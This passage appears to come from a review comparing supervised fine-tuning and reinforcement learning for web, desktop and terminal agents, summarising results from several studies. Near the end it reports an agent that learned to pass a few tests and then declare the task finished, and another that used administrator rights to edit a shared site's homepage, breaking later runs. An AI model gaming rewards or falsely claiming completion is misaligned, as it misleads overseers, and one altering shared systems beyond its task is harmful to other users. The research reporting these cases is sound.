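| SFT, then RL | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 63.3 ± 2.2 | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 28.8 ± 2.0 |
| Teacher (Llama 3.3 70B) | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

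SFT alone beat RL alone in every column, by 12 to 20 points. It also raised success by 22 points on unseen WorkArena tasks and by 20 points on new goals within familiar tasks. An agent that could only replay recorded runs would not have improved as much on the unseen tasks, although knowing ServiceNow's menus would help with any of these tasks.

Adding RL after SFT raised the score on unseen WorkArena tasks by 2.4 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the true gain could be zero. On new goals within familiar WorkArena tasks, RL added 7.0 points, which is just outside the margin. On MiniWoB++, it added 12.0 points on new goals and 6.6 on new tasks. A second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, also gained more on new goals than on new tasks on both benchmarks. It was trained with rejection fine-tuning, which the researchers found more stable than GRPO for that model. New goals showed the larger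 gain in all four comparisons, though none of these differences is reliable alone.

The researchers chose each run's checkpoint by its score on new goals, which makes those scores a little optimistic. They also reported the best two of ten RL runs, which favours the RL results. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

On unseen MiniWoB++ tasks, SFT followed by RL matched the best result from SFT alone with about 6 exaFLOPs of computation instead of 11 (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), partly because running a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes a lot of computation. Switching to RL early, but not immediately, worked best.

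However, 14 of WorkArena's 33 tasks stayed completely unsolved with either method. The researchers blame the teacher's limits and the lack of rewards. If the teacher can't sort a list, the student has no successful demonstrations of sorting to copy. If the student also fails every attempt, GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

### Why RL often needs demonstrations first

In *WEBAGENT-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from RL. They first trained the agents to imitate 9,460 public trajectories, then used a version of GRPO for multi-step tasks to train them on 647 WebArena tasks. The table gives success rates on WebArena-Lite.

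| Model | Untrained | After cloning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1 | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5 | 20.6 | 44.8 |

RL added as much as cloning for the smaller model and twice as much for the larger one. Both gains are too large to be due to chance. But the training tasks are the rest of WebArena, on the same sites, so some test tasks may closely resemble them. The gains also varied by site: Llama rose from 6.7% to 56.7% on GitLab but fell from 33.3% to 23.1% on the map site.

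When Wei and colleagues skipped behavior cloning and applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-3B, the model got slightly worse. It often left out required parts of an action, so it rarely received a reward. If each attempt has a 6.1% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group will fail $0.939^8 \approx 60\%$ of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal. The real proportion is probably higher, because a weak model's few successes tend to come from the same easy tasks.

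Demonstrations can therefore be essential to RL without teaching the agent much about solving tasks. They may only need to teach it to write valid actions and succeed occasionally. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) supports this. Its search agents reached similar final scores with and without SFT before RL. Without SFT, however, training sometimes collapsed and the agent produced garbled commands, which never happened after SFT. These agents had only a few kinds of action to learn, so the result may not hold for browser agents.

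Partial credit is another way to give RL something to learn from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *INFINITEWEB*, generated artificial websites whose code records progress through each task, such as viewing a product or adding it to the basket. They had an agent attempt 4,000 tasks four times each. The four attempts received different scores on 174 tasks when only complete success was rewarded, and on 767 tasks with partial credit.

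Better demonstrations don't necessarily lead to larger gains from RL. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on demonstrations with long reasoning traces, it scored higher before RL (24.5% versus 20.0%) but lower afterwards (30.3% versus 33.9%). They suspect that the model had learned fixed patterns of reasoning and explored less. The final scores differ by only six tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

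### From one environment to another

RL agents can also specialise. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in one of five environments, without demonstrations, and tested it in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld (household chores), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making Minecraft items) and BabyAI (moving around a simple grid). The table shows scores out of 100, with those from the training environment in italics.

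| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | *86.5* | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | *46.1* | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | *80.9* | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | *92.0* | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | *88.8* |

Training on WebShop raised scores on WebShop by 57.9 points and scores in other environments by an average of 4.75. Across all five agents, the average gain in unfamiliar environments was 3.4 points. Excluding BabyAI, where every kind of training helped, the average gain was under 2 points.

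The agents generalised well within an environment. An agent trained with RL on only the easy WebShop tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones, but little of what it learned was useful outside WebShop.

Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, the largest gain across environments, plausibly because the procedure for writing a good search query works in both. In Xi and colleagues' example, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details and picked the right product.

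Training on BabyAI, on the other hand, cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list. This would be a shortcut learned through RL, much like relying on element 12 in the toy shop. But the explanation doesn't fit their 3-billion-parameter model well, because BabyAI training raised that model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 and lowered its ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. Depending on a list of actions may do harm, but that doesn't predict which environments an agent will do worse in.

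These comparisons are with untrained models, so they don't show whether SFT would have transferred better or worse. They also suggest training in more environments as a remedy. An agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft kept its WebShop score (86.3 compared with 86.5) and did slightly better on TextCraft than one trained only there. Agents trained in all five environments one after another did about as well as those trained on a mixture. These results fit the evidence from maths and science questions that RL causes little forgetting.

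These agents also show that RL doesn't always need demonstrations. On ALFWorld, where only complete success earns a reward, RL alone raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 13.2% to 91.8%. Before RL, the model succeeded about twice as often as Wei and colleagues' model did on WebArena-Lite, and ALFWorld's text commands are simpler than browser actions.

### New subjects, same interface

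RL transferred much better in a study of terminal agents, which operate a computer by typing commands. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 78,000 demonstrations, then trained it with RL on about 800 tasks from two domains, debugging and systems. They tested it on held-out tasks from eight domains.

| Domain | After SFT | After RL on two domains |
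|---|---|---|
| Debugging (trained) | 43.5 | 52.2 |
| Systems (trained) | 26.2 | 46.4 |
| Building software | 34.4 | 45.9 |
| Data | 29.2 | 47.7 |
| Graphs | 28.1 | 53.1 |
| Numerical work | 45.5 | 57.6 |
| Security | 21.9 | 46.9 |
| Text | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| All | 32.3 | 49.2 |

The agent improved in all six untrained domains. Weighted by task counts inferred from the percentages, the average gain was about 17 points in those domains and about 16 in the two trained ones. RL on all eight domains gave an overall score of 53.9%, less than 5 points higher than RL on just two.

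The terminal study and Xi and colleagues' study tested different kinds of change, which may explain why their results look opposite. In the terminal study, the subject changed while the commands, format and style of task stayed the same, and all the tasks came from one artificial collection. In Xi and colleagues' study, the agent faced new actions and observations as well as new subjects. For web agents, this suggests that RL on a few sites might carry over to other subjects more easily than to interfaces that work differently.

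Gains from reinforcement learning don't always transfer to new kinds of tasks. In *ComputerSD* (2026), GRPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score on familiar categories of desktop tasks from 40.5% to 48.2%, but its score on held-out categories fell from 23.0% to 21.6%. Its score on a separate set of Windows tasks rose from 19.2% to 23.3%. The paper's own method, which adds guidance on individual tokens, reached 27.5% on the held-out categories and scored nearly the same as GRPO on the familiar ones. GRPO's weak transfer to the held-out categories may therefore come partly from rewarding only the final outcome.

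### Persistence, finishing and avoiding loops

Yao and colleagues suggest that SFT and pretraining supply skills, such as installing a package or searching a file, while RL teaches the agent when to use them. They call the second kind of competence "behaviours", which include inspecting files before acting and abandoning an approach that isn't working.

To test this, they had GPT-5.4 mark which of 60 skills appeared in each run before and after RL. Skills that were rare before RL were still rare afterwards, and the same skills tended to appear together (a correlation of 0.83). But there was a large change in which tasks used similar skills (a correlation of 0.27). The lower figure is hard to interpret without a comparison between two runs of the same unchanged model, which would also differ somewhat.

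They also tried to predict success from the runs. A classifier given only the skills and task categories that appeared ranked a random successful run above a random failed one about 55% of the time, little better than chance. One given behaviours, such as how often the agent repeated itself, did so 64% of the time after SFT and 74% after RL. But the list of skills recorded only whether the agent used a skill, not how well, so this is weaker support than it may seem. For example, an agent that runs the right test and misreads the result gets the same mark as one that reads it correctly.

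Zhang and colleagues tested whether habits learned on websites carry over to other software. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an existing computer-use agent, with GRPO on 600 tasks from their artificial websites. Its score rose from 23.0% to 28.7% on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, from 24.5% to 31.4% on the desktop tasks of OSWorld, and from 6.4% to 10.3% on phone tasks. The gain on live sites is about 17 of 300 tasks and could be chance, but the gains on all three benchmarks are more convincing together.

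They then compared desktop runs where the original agent failed every time and the trained one succeeded every time, and found three differences:

- The trained agent was more persistent. When asked to change a program's language to Arabic, the original agent scrolled through the list, decided Arabic wasn't visible and gave up after 5 steps. The trained one typed the name, cleared it, scrolled and tried again until it found the option.
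- It finished tasks. When asked to install Spotify, the original agent stopped at the search results. The trained one clicked the install button, entered the password and waited for the installation to finish.
- It avoided loops. After attaching a file to an email, the original agent kept opening and closing the file picker until it ran out of steps.

These examples show how the agent can improve, but not how often each habit caused the improvement. They also come only from runs where training helped, so they leave out any cases where the new habits did harm. Persistence doesn't help when a task is impossible, and the RL agent in Lv and colleagues' tool tests rarely refused such tasks.

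### Whether these habits are reasoning

The habits do carry over to new tasks, which is reuse in a limited sense, but some of them require very little understanding. In the toy shop, suppose an agent types into element 12, gets an error because that is now the gift-card link, and tries element 13. It finds the search box without reading any labels. On a test of redesigned pages, trying again after an error can improve the agent's score as much as learning to find search boxes by their function, at least where mistakes do little harm.

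Teaching an agent to avoid loops can be equally simple. Yao and colleagues subtracted a small amount from the advantage of any turn whose command and output closely resembled an earlier turn's. The agent repeated itself less and its average score rose. When they instead rewarded the agent for checking its work before finishing, it checked more often but did not succeed more often. They conclude that checking is a sign of success, not a cause. The agent may also have learned to run a check without using the result.

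Finishing a task seems closer to reasoning, because the agent has to compare what the user asked for with what is on the screen. In the Spotify example, the agent had to recognise that a page of search results is not an installed program. None of these experiments tested whether the agents' written reasoning guided such decisions (trace-dependence).

The reward also affects what RL teaches. In another experiment by Yao and colleagues, an agent trained on a narrow set of demonstrations received partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. It learned to pass a few and then declare the task finished. Its training scores rose while its scores on other benchmarks fell. Training first on more varied demonstrations prevented this, perhaps because the agent could already solve more of the tasks properly. Agents given partial credit got better at finishing tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study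 but worse in this one, so partial credit doesn't reliably have either effect.

Agents can also find methods that no developer intended. During long training runs in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, some agents had administrator rights on WorkArena. One agent edited the homepage to add a direct link to the hardware order form instead of going through the catalogue. This plan was new and effective, so it might count as reasoning by some definitions. The edit also changed the site for every later agent, some of which failed.

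### How current agents combine the two

Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026) is a detailed example of current practice. UI-Mate-27B operates desktop software, including browsers, from screenshots. It scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, compared with 52.5% for the model it started from and 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Its score was the highest among the open-weight models the researchers compared in August 2026. The 24.5-point gain came from SFT and RL together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

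The demonstrations came from agents and people. The researchers kept an agent's run only if a judge model found evidence for every required result. They varied wallpapers, desktop layouts and application settings so that the agent could not rely on incidental details. For the human recordings, a teacher model wrote the missing reasoning without changing the person's actions. The researchers also replaced screenshots in which the cursor was already on the target, because the agent could otherwise learn to click wherever the cursor was. These steps address several of the shortcuts described earlier, but the researchers don't isolate the effect of each one.

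RL came next, on tasks that software could check. The researchers describe SFT as teaching the agent to write valid actions, find things on the screen and choose actions. They credit RL with better planning, tracking of progress and recovery from errors. In their version of GRPO, every turn of a run counts separately. Failed runs tend to be longer, so they would have too much influence if the advantage were measured against the ordinary average. UI-Mate therefore uses an average weighted by length,

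$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i T_i R_i}{\sum_i T_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of turns in attempt $i$ and $R_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The advantage of each turn is $R_i - \mu$.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the kettle task succeed in 10 turns each, and the other six fail after 20 turns each. Subtracting the ordinary average of 0.25 gives each of the 20 successful turns +0.75, or +15 in total, and each of the 120 failed turns −0.25, or −30 in total. Training would then discourage the failed turns twice as strongly overall as it encouraged the successful ones. Weighting the average by the number of turns gives $20/140 \approx 0.14$, and the totals balance at about +17 and −17.

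The researchers could also have a teacher model mark the steps that made progress or caused a failure, and adjust the advantages accordingly. Training can then avoid penalizing a correct search for a later mistake at the checkout.

Much of the work went into the checks. Each one had to reject the starting state and accept a finished example, yet about 18% of the checks that passed this test didn't match their instructions. Many were too strict, and others tested almost nothing. Yao and colleagues found at least one problem in more than 60% of a public collection of terminal tasks. RL produced larger gains when they trained on less than 30% of the collection, chosen for quality, than when they used all of it.

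Other recent computer-use agents also go through SFT before RL. *CUA-Master* (2026) uses several rounds of SFT on a growing set of verified runs, restarting from the original model each time, and turns to RL once progress levels off. In *CUA-Lite* (2026), SFT on GPT-5.5's runs raised Qwen3.5-4B's WebVoyager score from 14.8% to 60.0% before GRPO. When the demonstrations contained no reasoning, the score reached 48.7%. Demonstrations therefore still produce large gains in agents that later go through RL.

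UI-Mate can also use a demonstration while it works. The software divides a recording into subtasks and shows the agent the current one, without screen positions. To keep the agent from copying the next step without looking at the screen, the researchers included training examples whose instructions didn't match the screen or were unrelated to it. They also left out minor actions, such as scrolling or closing a pop-up, so the agent had to work these out itself. Demonstrations of the same tasks raised the agent's success rate on 33 long office tasks from 17.2% to 35.4%. This result doesn't show whether the agent can adapt a procedure to a different task. To test this, the researchers recorded demonstrations of related tasks, but they have so far tried only ten, in a pilot.
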